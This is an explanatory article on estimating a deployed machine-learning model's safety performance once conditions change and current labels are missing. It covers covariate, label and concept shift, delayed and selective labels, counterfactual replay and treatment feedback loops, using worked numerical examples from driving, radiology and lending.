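# Re-evaluating the safety of a deployed model without new labelled data

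## Why a safety score from before deployment can stop being true

Before developers deploy a machine-learning model for work in which its mistakes can hurt people, such as finding pedestrians for a car's brakes or sorting patients by urgency, they usually measure how often it fails. They run it on cases whose correct answers they already have, count the errors, and treat the score as evidence that the model is safe enough to use. Re-evaluation repeats that measurement after deployment, when the conditions of use have changed or may have. This is difficult because new cases mostly arrive without correct answers, so researchers in statistics, machine learning and safety engineering have developed methods for judging the model's current performance without them.

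The *ground truth* of a case is the correct answer against which people judge the model's output, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian. A *label* is a record of the ground truth for one case. A label can be wrong, for example if the person who labelled the image missed a pedestrian in the dark. *Reference data* are the labelled cases on which the developers know the model's performance, usually the test set from before deployment. *Operational data* are the inputs the model receives in real use and the outputs it gives.

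A *safety performance indicator* is a measured quantity on which a safety claim depends, such as the rate of missed pedestrians. The term comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain that under this standard each indicator has a threshold and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. If the measured value crosses the threshold, the claim has failed. They also point out that a claim can fail without its indicator crossing the threshold.

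Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use the example of a model that detects traffic cones at highway construction sites. The evidence for its performance is a test in which it found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, a recall (the share of cones present that the model finds) of 95.66%. Whether that figure still holds next month depends on how closely the cones it encounters then resemble those in the test, in distance, lighting, clutter and anything else that affects the detector.

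### An indicator is an average over a mix

Any error rate of this sort is a weighted average. Sort the inputs into kinds, write $w_k$ for the share of inputs that are of kind $k$ and $e_k$ for the model's error rate on that kind, and the overall rate is

$$R = \sum_k w_k\, e_k .$$

The error rates $e_k$ depend on the model and on how the kinds are defined, while the weights $w_k$ depend on where and when the data were collected.

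Take an invented pedestrian detector that errs on 1% of day images and 8% of night images. Its developers test it on 900 day images and 100 night images, and count nine errors among the first and eight among the second:

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 8\% = 1.7\%.$$

Then the operator adds an evening service and half of all driving happens at night:

$$0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 8\% = 4.5\%.$$

The true error rate is now more than two and a half times the recorded rate. The model has not changed, and there are no new kinds of image, since the test set also included night images. For a night share of $q$, the error rate is $1\% + 7\% \times q$, so each additional ten percentage points of night driving adds 0.7 percentage points of error. A safety claim of "below 3%" would have failed, probably in autumn, when night driving passed about 29% of the total.

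A change in the mix of images matters more when a model's miss rates differ more between the kinds of image. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li et al., 2023) tested eight real pedestrian detectors and found that on average they missed 18.80% of adults by day and 37.72% at night. The gap varied widely between detectors. Faster R-CNN's miss rate rose from 4.50% by day to 7.34% at night, while CSP's rose from 28.64% to 63.42%. If the share of night images grew from one-tenth to one-half, as in the invented example, Faster R-CNN's overall miss rate would rise by about one percentage point and CSP's by about fourteen. The mix can also change in ways unrelated to light. By day, the same eight detectors missed an average of 41.25% of children, so a new route past a school would raise the average miss rate even if the hours of driving stayed the same.

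Emergency brakes that detect pedestrians were an extreme case of a mismatch between test conditions and use on American roads. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had rated these systems only in daylight, so the ratings gave no weight to performance at night. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (IIHS, 2022) describes a study in which Jessica Cicchino used nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes to compare pedestrian crash rates for cars with and without the system. Cars with the system had 32% lower odds of a pedestrian crash in daylight and 33% lower odds under artificial light. The system made no difference on unlit roads at night, and about three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. The breakdown by lighting uses a subset of nearly 650 crashes, so it is less precise than the overall figure of 27%. IIHS then began developing a night test.

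The split between lit and unlit roads also shows a weakness in the invented example. The calculated overall error rate of 4.5% is right only if the night images in operation resemble those in the test set. If the test images came from city streets with lamps and the new service runs on country roads, 8% is no longer the night error rate, and "night" was too coarse a kind. The test sample is also small. Real developers would have to estimate the 8% from their 100 night images, and eight errors in 100 are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true night rate anywhere from about 3.5% to 15%. That uncertainty hardly affected the overall rate when night was a tenth of the driving, but when night is half, the overall rate could be anywhere from roughly 2% to 8%.

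### Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task

A common safeguard for deployed models is *out-of-distribution detection*, a check for inputs unlike those the developers used to build the model. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain its purpose using the operating domain, the set of conditions for which the safety claims hold. A self-driving car built for Europe has left that domain if it encounters a Chinese traffic sign. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the model may not have learned it because too few training images contained it. In both cases, detecting the unfamiliar sign immediately lets the car slow down or hand over to a person.

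A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would have raised no alarm in the day and night example, because every night image resembled images in the test set. An operating domain of "city streets, day and night" also allows night driving to make up either a tenth or half of the total. *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift* (Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou, 2023) likewise distinguishes its work on re-evaluation from outlier detection, noting that the indicator can change even if every operational input is within the distribution.

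A model can also fail on familiar data. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn of this in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, and add that unfamiliar data are not always dangerous. The best image classifier in their survey correctly classified close to 91% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection, so it was wrong on about one in eleven images of the kind it had trained on. An alarm for unfamiliar data would not be expected to flag those errors. Ferreira and colleagues prefer to judge a monitor by how well it catches wrong outputs.

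Out-of-distribution detection produces a decision about one input in time to act on it, while re-evaluation produces a number for a whole period of operation, which someone can compare with the threshold in the safety case. Both tasks have to deal with inputs of a truly new kind. Such inputs add a term with an unmeasured error rate to the sum above, and rearranging the old test results cannot supply that rate.

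### Three kinds of shift

The sum over kinds has a more exact form, which makes it possible to say what else may change besides the mix of inputs. Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct answer, $f(x)$ for the model's output, and $\ell$ for a penalty that is 1 when the output is wrong and 0 when it is right. Then

$$R = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\;\ell(f(x),y), \qquad p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y).$$

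Here $p(x,y)$ is how often an input and answer occur together, and $p(y \mid x)$ is how often that answer occurs among cases with that input. The two ways of splitting $p(x,y)$ lead to different assumptions about what has stayed the same.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$, the relation between an input and its correct answer, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The invented detector is a milder example. Darkness makes a person harder to see but doesn't change the correct label.

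In *label shift* the frequency of each correct answer, $p(y)$, changes, while the inputs typical of each answer, $p(x \mid y)$, stay the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a pneumonia predictor trained in August, before an outbreak. Pneumonia causes the same symptoms during the outbreak, but more patients have it, so a cough is more likely to be a sign of pneumonia than it was in August.

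A made-up example shows how much the choice between these two assumptions can affect the estimated error. Suppose that 80% of patients with pneumonia cough, that 20% of the others do, and that a triage model sends home everyone without a cough. In August, 5% of patients have pneumonia, so 23% of all patients cough and the model sends home 1% of all patients with undetected pneumonia. Later the clinic notices that 38% of its patients cough. Under label shift, an outbreak has raised the share with pneumonia to 30%, and the missed cases have risen to 6% of all patients. Under covariate shift, the clinic is perhaps receiving more referrals for cough, patients with and without a cough are each as likely to have pneumonia as they were in August, and the missed cases have fallen to 0.8%. The unlabelled data are consistent with both explanations. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution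 Performance* (2022) makes the general point that a method which estimates the error correctly under one of these assumptions will get it wrong under the other.

A change in how often each answer occurs can also satisfy both definitions at once. It does so when the input determines the answer, as a clearly written digit does, but not when the input leaves more than one answer possible, as a cough does.

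*Concept shift* is a change in the relation $p(y \mid x)$. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the examples of soft drink names in the United States, which vary by region, and diagnostic criteria for mental illness. After the criteria are revised, a patient with an unchanged history may have a different correct diagnosis, and older labels may be wrong by the current standard. Reweighting the old cases does not help then, because it leaves the wrong labels in place.

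Authors use these terms differently. Hodge and colleagues group label and concept shift together as "semantic shifts", and illustrate label shift with the arrival of an entirely new class. Ferreira and colleagues use "semantic shift" for a different kind of change, such as when a pedestrian detector trained in summer is used on people in winter clothes. Real changes also combine different kinds of shift. A hospital robot moved from working among staff to working among patients may receive different inputs and need to give different answers for some of them.

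### What an ordinary re-evaluation needs

Ideally, the operator of the pedestrian detector would draw a thousand images at random from the current month, have people mark the pedestrians in them, and count errors the same way the developers did before deployment. With a true error rate of 4.5%, the measured rate would usually be within about 1.3 percentage points of the true one, which is close enough to show that the earlier figure of 1.7% no longer holds. This procedure requires a representative sample of current inputs, correct answers for that sample, and the same measure as before.

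A runtime monitor can easily end up measuring something different from the original test. Herd and Heinemann's monitor does not recompute recall. It checks each video frame and records a violation when the detector has missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. A detector that missed four out of every ten nearby cones in every frame would produce no violations, although its recall on those cones would be 60%, compared with 95.66% in the original test. The frame-by-frame rule may well be a sensible warning signal, but it cannot confirm that recall is still as high as it was in that test.

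Staged tests keep the same safety measure and have known correct answers, but their cases are not a representative sample of what a deployed model encounters. The American Automobile Association (AAA) repeated its 2019 night trial of pedestrian braking with newer cars. *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (AAA, 2025) reports that the share of collisions avoided rose from 0% to 60%. The testers knew a pedestrian was present in every run because they had placed an adult dummy there, crossing at a right angle on flat, dry asphalt in front of four car models travelling at 25 mph. When they dressed the dummy in high-visibility clothing, the night-time results ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection. The trial is good evidence that such systems have improved, but it does not give an error rate for a particular fleet on its own roads, where the mix of speeds, clothing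 and weather may differ from the test.

Operators of a deployed model usually lack the correct answers for new inputs. Cheng and colleagues start from the premise that collecting new operational data and creating ground truth for them is often impossible while the system is running. They also plan for the images being unavailable, so they use summaries of the network's internal activity that the device can compute on the spot. Herd and Heinemann could count missed cones frame by frame because their monitoring ran in a simulator that supplied the true position of every cone. A car on a real road has no such record, and in other uses the correct answer may arrive months late, require an expert's time, or never arrive.

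## Which true labels can be obtained in operation

A bank that uses a model to stop fraudulent card payments eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, but too late to judge the model's current performance. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes such delays in three businesses. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation, a customer's report or a chargeback, in which the card issuer takes the money back from the merchant. A subscription service knows it has lost a customer only after the customer has been inactive for some time, and a lender learns of a default months after granting the loan.

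The operator can wait for true labels to arrive and then score the model on those cases. This gives a real error rate, but for a past period. If labels take three months to arrive and the model deteriorated in March, the operator finds out in June.

Scoring too early can also give a wrong figure, because true labels arrive sooner for some cases than for others. Suppose that 1,000 payments in one month are fraudulent and the model flags 800 of them. Investigators check flagged payments within a week and confirm all 800. The bank learns of the other 200 only when customers report them, and after a month customers have reported 100. The bank then knows of 900 frauds, of which the model missed 100, so the miss rate appears to be 11% when it is actually 20%. The bank can correct for the missing reports if it knows from earlier years how quickly customers report fraud and if that pace has not changed.

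While engineers wait for true labels, they often watch for changes in the input data. Leest and colleagues point out that these changes correlate only weakly with a loss of performance. For example, a failed database operation that empties a whole group of columns may hardly affect a model, while slightly outdated values in one other column may seriously reduce its performance.

### Answers that need an expert

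A radiologist can often label a chest scan by looking at the image, so labelling mainly takes the radiologist's time. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed six radiologists in the United States and ten in Europe. These radiologists most often checked a model by manually comparing its output on past cases with the radiologist's report. Much of this experience came from evaluations before deployment. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring any model at the time, mainly because their projects were still in an early validation phase. The radiologists complained most often about a lack of time and resources, and one had done the work unpaid.

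The researchers looked for radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, so the average department may well do less. Chow and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the model's diagnoses with the radiologist's.

Some departments try to save time by having radiologists click an on-screen button to agree or disagree with the model. One interviewee objected that some colleagues click and others don't, and that people tend to click when the model is wrong and ignore normal cases. Thirty "disagree" clicks in a month therefore do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many other outputs the radiologists checked. Another department asked its radiologists to put a structured code in every chest X-ray report. This makes the comparison quick and covers every case, but only for findings that have a code.

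Even a large hospital with its own AI team relies on people to notice wrong outputs. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic monitors 17 algorithms developed in-house, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Software detects technical failures, such as a computer running out of memory, and alerts the IT staff. Weekly counts also revealed that two algorithms had stopped running because images no longer reached them. But an algorithm that runs normally and marks the wrong region of a scan triggers no alert. Cook and colleagues write that a person has to find such errors, and often reports them in a support ticket.

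Mayo Clinic's staff review the output of all 17 algorithms but do not always leave a usable label. For four algorithms, radiologists can accept a result, reject it or send it back for correction in a special viewer, but they can also use it without recording a verdict. One new user recorded verdicts on the body composition algorithm by mistake while looking for another algorithm's results. For nine of the 17, the hospital captures no formal verdicts.

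The most informative labels at Mayo Clinic come from three algorithms that outline structures in a scan. Specialists correct the outlines as part of their ordinary work, and the hospital keeps the corrected versions. Its staff can then compare the algorithm's outline $A$ with the corrected outline $B$ using the Dice coefficient,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

where $|A|$ is the area or volume inside the outline and $A \cap B$ is the part inside both. The value is 1 if the outlines are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. These labels need no extra reading. A specialist who starts from the algorithm's outline may leave small errors in place, however, so the measured overlap is probably somewhat too high.

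Human review gets harder as use grows. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists this among the main barriers to monitoring. Operators of language models often use another model to grade the outputs, and then have to find out how often the grader is wrong.

### Reports that stand in for the truth

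When a hospital compares a model's output with the radiologist's report, it treats the report as the ground truth. Chow and colleagues note that radiology societies accept the report as a common substitute for ground truth but acknowledge its limitations. If a radiologist overlooks a nodule that the model finds, the comparison wrongly counts the finding as a false alarm.

Reading thousands of reports also takes time, so one American radiologist who was interviewed used language-processing software to extract the diagnosis from each. The radiologist accepted that the software made mistakes but thought that large volumes might reduce the noise enough. Large volumes do reduce random scatter, but they don't correct mistakes that mostly push the result in one direction. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a nodule and that the model finds 90 of them, with no false alarms. The software recognises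 all 100 reports of a nodule but also wrongly finds one in 3% of the other 900 reports, perhaps because the wording is ambiguous, which adds 27 nodules that do not exist. The model then appears to have missed 37 of 127 nodules, or 29%, when it really missed 10%, and the figure would still be 29% for a million X-rays at the same rates.

Two other interviewees doubted the method for much the same reason. A hospital can measure the software's error rate by having people read a sample of the reports. It could also track only changes in the miss rate rather than its level, but then a new reporting style could look like a change in the model.

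Reports have a further weakness as labels if the person writing them has already seen the model's output. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform at two trusts of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). At each site, four readers accepted or rejected a model's findings on past chest X-rays, in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at one site and rose at the other, from about 70% to about 83% on the fitted trend. Luis and colleagues had no ground truth for the images, so they could not tell whether these readers had learned when to trust the model or had started to defer to it. The trend itself is also uncertain, because there were only four readers and none of them individually showed a statistically clear change. But if readers do start to defer to a model, a hospital that uses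 their reports as labels will see the model's measured accuracy rise even though the model has not improved. Having some images read before the reader sees the output would avoid this, but it would take more expert time.

### When braking hides whether braking was needed

If a car's safety monitor brakes and no collision follows, we cannot tell from the outcome whether the braking prevented a collision or the road was clear all along.

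*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) sets out a way to label such decisions. In the paper, a monitor repeatedly checks the movement that the car's main software proposes, and either allows it or intervenes. The assessors need a rule for what the monitor should have done, which must be fixed in advance and must not use the monitor's own score. For example, intervening is correct if the proposed movement would have violated a stated safety condition, and allowing it is correct otherwise.

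If the monitor allows the movement and nothing later interferes with it, the car's sensors record what happens next, and the assessors can apply the rule to that recording. The Safety Pilot, a large American field trial of connected vehicles, worked similarly. It recorded video, along with vehicle and sensor data ten times a second, and analysts sorted events into valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and cases where the system correctly gave no alert.

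If the monitor intervenes, no recording exists of what would have happened otherwise, so the assessors have to reconstruct it by *counterfactual replay*. They take the data from before the intervention, simulate the car carrying out its original plan, and check whether the safety condition fails. Other road users might also have behaved differently if the car had not braked, so their reactions may have to be simulated too. Salako and Muhammad cite work on self-driving cars on public roads that did this. The resulting label depends on how realistic the simulated reactions are.

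They illustrate the method with a made-up log of six consecutive decisions:

| Decision | Car's speed (m/s) | Distance to object (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Monitor's output | Correct output | Source of label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | 14.9 | 24.6 | 7.4 | allow | allow | observation | correct |
| 418 | 15.1 | 23.9 | 7.6 | intervene | intervene | replay | correct |
| 419 | 14.9 | 23.1 | 7.5 | intervene | intervene | replay | correct |
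| 420 | 14.8 | 22.4 | 7.3 | intervene | allow | replay | false alarm |
| 421 | 14.6 | 21.6 | 7.1 | allow | allow | observation | correct |
| 422 | 14.5 | 20.9 | 7.3 | allow | intervene | observation | miss |

Dividing distance by closing speed gives the time until the car would reach the object. This time is 3.08 seconds for decision 419, where the intervention was correct, and 3.07 seconds for decision 420, where it was a false alarm. The full log would contain other data that could explain the different labels, but when cases are this close, a small change in the simulation could easily change the label. Decision 417 has a label from observation even though the monitor intervened immediately afterwards. Under Salako and Muhammad's rule, that label is valid only if the intervention did not change the part of the future that the assessors needed to see.

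In Salako and Muhammad's example, the complete log holds 50,000 decisions made under one set of driving conditions, with two false alarms and two misses. If replay had mislabelled one of the false alarms, the true false-alarm rate would be half the measured one. Salako and Muhammad say their statistical analysis does not model uncertainty in the labels.

A manufacturer can avoid some of this guesswork by running a new system in *shadow mode*, in which it makes decisions but cannot act on them. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese car maker Li Auto did this with an automatic emergency braking model. For the first 10 million kilometres, the model only recorded when it would have braked. Experts reviewed each decision, with an independent second check, and found more than 100 valid activations for each false one.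 The model did not alter the outcome, but the driver could still brake or swerve, so the recordings did not always show what would have happened if the driver had not reacted.

This is good evidence that the model rarely brakes without reason, but it does not give a miss rate. The experts reviewed only the moments when the model would have braked, so their review left out cases where the model failed to detect a pedestrian.

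After Li Auto switched on the braking, it measured 35% more distance driven per accident than with the earlier rule-based system. It counted accidents from users' reports and impact sensors. Such a count can include accidents that no braking system could have prevented, and it leaves out unnecessary braking and missed hazards that ended without a collision.

Li Auto also used replay to test the model on 2,000 recorded accident scenarios and 6,000 harmless but potentially misleading ones. In these tests, the simulated car brakes when the model triggers braking, while all other road users continue along their recorded paths. This is a reasonable approximation for the first moments after braking, but it leaves out any reaction to the braking, such as a following driver slowing down.

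Experts can also disagree about whether a situation called for braking. Wang and colleagues report that the people who labelled their training data had different tolerances for risk, which made the labels unreliable near the point where braking becomes necessary. An initial model got about 70,000 of roughly a million labelled examples wrong, and they stopped using those 70,000 labels in part of the training. Doing this to a test set would be a mistake because it would remove errors the test is supposed to count.

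### Treatment that prevents the predicted event

Hospitals face a similar problem with models that predict harm to patients. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of TREWS, a system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. After an alert, clinicians order antibiotics sooner and more often. If the patient then does not develop septic shock, the prediction may have been wrong, or the antibiotics may have worked.

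A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. A hospital's model assigns a 10% risk of shock to 500 patients and a 50% risk to another 500, and both figures are correct for patients who receive only standard care. Clinicians give extra treatment to 400 of the high-risk patients, which halves their risk. Of these 400 patients, 100 go into shock, and so do 50 of the 100 high-risk patients who receive only standard care. The observed rate in the high-risk group is therefore 30%, so the model appears to overestimate the risk even though its prediction was correct for standard care.

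*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the direction of this error for a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital. If clinicians tend to treat the patients with high predicted risk, the share of positive predictions that come true will look too low, and the share of negative predictions that come true too high.

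Leaving out the treated patients does not solve the problem if the hospital then calculates an overall rate for the rest. In the invented hospital, 600 patients receive only standard care, and 100 of them go into shock, or about 17%. Without any extra treatment, the rate among all 1,000 patients would have been 30%. The rate among the 600 is lower because clinicians gave extra treatment to most of the high-risk patients, who are therefore not in that group.

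The 2022 paper's remedy is to monitor *conditional performance*, which means comparing outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk. Among the hospital's patients without extra treatment, 10% of the low-risk group and 50% of the high-risk group go into shock, as predicted. If the high-risk figure later rises to 70%, the model is underestimating that group's risk.

This comparison is valid under a condition known as *conditional exchangeability*. Write $f(X)$ for the predicted risk, $A$ for whether the patient receives extra treatment, and $Y(0)$ for what would happen under standard care alone. The condition is

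$$Y(0) \perp A \mid f(X),$$

which means that among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. Clinicians may also base their decision on other information, such as age, provided that the hospital has recorded it and compares patients who match on that as well. The condition fails if clinicians pick out the patients who look sickest, using signs that nobody records. The high-risk patients left untreated are then healthier than the others in their group, and perhaps only 35% of them go into shock.

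Feng and colleagues show that monitoring can still work in that case if the selection has the same effect throughout. For every predicted risk $q$, the difference

$$h(q) = E[Y_t(0) \mid f_t(X_t) = q] - E[Y_t(0) \mid f_t(X_t) = q,\; A_t = 0]$$

must not depend on the time $t$. In the example, $h$ is 15 percentage points for the high-risk group. The hospital would not learn the true rate of 50%, but if the true rate rose by ten points, the observed rate would also rise by ten points. This fails if clinicians come to trust the model more and start treating different patients, which is a realistic prospect with a new system. For both conditions, the hospital must also keep the data it uses to update the model separate from the data it uses to monitor it.

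When clinicians treat more of the high-risk patients, fewer are left untreated whose outcomes could reveal the model's errors. Treating nearly all high-risk patients may be good medicine, but it can delay finding out that the model has deteriorated.

Randomising the treatment removes the need for these conditions. In the 2023 paper, Feng and colleagues consider randomly assigning patients to a follow-up appointment within five days or to no extra follow-up. A hospital might accept that for appointments, but it could hardly withhold antibiotics at random from patients with suspected sepsis. Randomising the treatment does not help if the prediction influences the label in another way. For example, Feng and colleagues mention that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because a model previously predicted a high risk of readmission.

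### Labels only for selected cases

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from learning the true label. A lender finds out whether the applicants it approved repay their loans, but not whether those it rejected would have. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) describes this as the *selective labels* problem and gives hiring and diagnostic tests as further examples. An employer sees only the work of people it has hired, and a hospital confirms a disease only in patients it has tested.

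A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 have a steady income and 400 an irregular one. Its model makes wrong predictions about repayment for 5% of the first group and 20% of the second, so its true error rate is 11%. The lender approves 540 applicants with a steady income and 100 with an irregular one. Among these 640 people, it finds 47 wrong predictions, 27 in the first group and 20 in the second, which gives an error rate of only 7.3%.

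The usual remedy is to give each labelled case a weight that makes up for similar cases without a label. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability that a case with recorded features $x$ receives a label, and $\ell_i$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, the estimated error rate over $n$ cases is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i\ \text{labelled}} \frac{\ell_i}{\pi(x_i)}.$$

The lender approved 90% of applicants with a steady income and 25% of the others. The estimate is therefore $(27/0.9 + 20/0.25)/1000 = 11\%$, which is correct.

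This works only if approval was effectively random among applicants with the same recorded features. If loan officers approved people with irregular incomes because they made a good impression at interview, those people may differ from the rejected ones in ways that the weights do not capture. Ulichney and Coston point out that nobody can test this assumption directly from the observed data. Their method also corrects for a move to a new population, which requires a second assumption that nobody can test directly from the data: that the change is a covariate shift. In experiments with intensive-care records, the method tracked the true error more closely than methods that correct for only one of the two problems.

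Each kind of case must also have some chance of receiving a label. If the lender rejects everyone with an irregular income, $\pi(x)$ is zero for that group and there are no labelled cases to reweight. Li Auto's expert review has the same problem. Moments when the model would not have braked had no chance of review, so reweighting the reviewed activations cannot produce a miss rate.

### What operators can record and keep

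Labelling a case later requires a record of it. Salako and Muhammad's method needs the software version, the synchronised sensor data and the driving conditions for each decision, and they acknowledge that logging all this may not always be feasible. If a device keeps only the summaries of the network's internal activity that Cheng and colleagues use, a person cannot tell from them whether the image contained a pedestrian.

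Privacy law and contracts can also prevent access to existing records. Rao and colleagues cite work on activity logs containing personal data, which a company cannot legally share without consent, and on privacy commitments to business customers, which can also prevent sharing. One of Chow and colleagues' interviewees said the biggest challenge in monitoring was agreeing on what data the hospital could share.

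One way around this is to run the monitoring software where the data is held. Luis and colleagues' platform processed the X-rays inside each NHS trust and shared only aggregate results that identified no patient. But people outside the trust cannot examine individual cases when those results look odd.

Locally stored data can also be deleted before it is needed. The platform kept its raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the researchers extracted one trust's data after that period, so they could report changes in the images and the models' outputs only for the other trust. Deleting records after 30 days would be an even bigger problem in lending, where the inputs would be gone long before the first defaults. An operator needs to keep records at least until the true labels arrive.

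### When no person reads the case

Many radiology labels exist only because a radiologist reads every image anyway. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) examines a proposal for radiologists to stop reading X-rays that a model classifies as normal. UK rules currently prohibit this because a human must sign off each report, but the company Oxipit has European approval for such a product.

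Under the proposal, radiologists would still read the X-rays that the model marks as abnormal, so a hospital would keep finding false alarms. It would lose the labels for X-rays marked as normal, which include every case of disease the model missed. Nash and colleagues warn that the usual discrepancy audits would no longer be possible. They also consider reports of patient harm an insufficient substitute, because most incidents involving medical devices go unreported.

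They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the model has reported as normal. For example, if a model reports 4,000 of 10,000 X-rays as normal, and radiologists re-read 400 of these and find missed abnormalities in two, the model has probably missed about 20 abnormal X-rays in total, because each re-read X-ray represents ten. If radiologists find abnormalities in 2,000 of the other 6,000 X-rays, the model's estimated sensitivity, the share of abnormal X-rays that it detects, is 2,000 out of 2,020, or 99%. This estimate depends on only two missed cases, so the size of the audit sample matters a great deal when failures are rare.

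Nash and colleagues are concerned that radiologists who see mostly abnormal images could become less reliable at recognising normal ones. Regularly giving them randomly chosen normal X-rays would help with this as well as with the audit. There is also no standard definition of a normal chest X-ray, and studies differ on whether to include minor, harmless findings. Until the hospital chooses a definition, two careful radiologists could disagree on whether the model has made an error.

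The following table lists the partial remedies for each obstacle and what an operator still does not know after using them.

| Obstacle | Partial remedy | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The answer arrives late | Wait, and correct for answers still to come | Current performance |
| Labelling takes an expert's time | Keep the corrections and codes that staff produce in ordinary work | Errors in outputs that nobody checked |
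| The label may be wrong | Check a sample of labels; have experts read cases before seeing the output | The truth where experts disagree |
| The system's action changes the outcome | Shadow mode; counterfactual replay | How other people would really have reacted |
| Treatment prevents the predicted event | Compare untreated patients with the same predicted risk | Whether unrecorded reasons for treatment have changed |
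| Only selected cases receive labels | Reweight the labelled cases | Errors in groups that never receive labels |
| Operators cannot keep or share inputs | Analyse them locally and share totals | Details of individual cases after deletion |
| No person reads the case | Re-read a random selection | The exact rate of rare misses |

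## What unlabelled data can and cannot reveal

An operator without current labels still has the reference data and the unlabelled operational data, but neither shows how inputs currently relate to their correct answers, $p(y \mid x)$. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the operator can determine a model's current accuracy only if these data are consistent with just one such relation. This holds even if the operator knows the reference data and the current mix of inputs perfectly, so collecting more unlabelled inputs would not help.

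### One set of data, two error rates

A made-up medical model sees one reading per patient, either low or high, and calls every high reading positive. Its developers tested it on 1,000 reference cases:

| Reading | Truly negative | Truly positive | Model's output | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 450 | 50 | negative | 50 |
| High | 150 | 350 | positive | 150 |

The model made 200 errors, a rate of 20%. In operation, 70% of readings are high instead of 50%, and no labels are available.

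Under covariate shift, each reading means what it meant before. One in ten patients with a low reading is positive, and three in ten with a high reading are negative, so the error rate is now

$$0.3 \times 10\% + 0.7 \times 30\% = 24\%.$$

Under label shift, positive patients produce the same readings as before, and so do negative patients, but the share of positives has changed. In the reference data, 350 of 400 positives had a high reading (87.5%), as did 150 of 600 negatives (25%). Write $\pi$ for the current share of positives. Since the model now calls 70% of patients positive,

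$$0.875\,\pi + 0.25\,(1-\pi) = 0.70, \qquad \pi = \frac{0.70-0.25}{0.875-0.25} = 72\%.$$

The share of positives has therefore risen from 40% to 72%. The model still misses 12.5% of positives and still raises a false alarm for 25% of negatives, which gives

$$0.72 \times 12.5\% + 0.28 \times 25\% = 9\% + 7\% = 16\%.$$

A safety claim of "at most 20% errors" fails under covariate shift and holds comfortably under label shift. But if missed positives are the dangerous errors, label shift is the worse case. Missed positives were 5% of all cases in the reference data, and they fall to 3% under covariate shift but rise to 9% under label shift.

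Without any assumptions, unlabelled data do not narrow the range of possible error rates. Every high reading may now be positive and every low one negative, in which case the model makes no errors, or the reverse may be true, in which case it is always wrong.

### Why no method works for every shift

The proof uses two relations that both fit everything the operator knows. In the example, covariate shift makes 10% of low readings and 70% of high readings positive, while label shift makes 30% and 90% positive. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that answers "negative" wherever a positive label is more likely under the first relation than under the second, and "positive" wherever it is less likely. This classifier makes more errors under the first relation, and the operator cannot tell which relation holds, so the operator cannot know the classifier's accuracy.

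If the first relation in the example comes from label shift, positives are more likely at both readings, and the constructed classifier labels everyone negative. It is wrong for 72% of patients under label shift and 52% under covariate shift. The other half of the proof covers the case where only one relation fits. The operator can then use that relation to calculate the error of any classifier and to build the best possible one for current conditions, which is why Garg and colleagues describe the two tasks as equally hard.

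The theorem concerns methods that should work for any classifier, but evaluating a particular model may require less information. For example, if a model labels every patient negative, its error rate is the share of patients who are positive. An operator who learns that share from another source can calculate the error rate without knowing which patients are positive.

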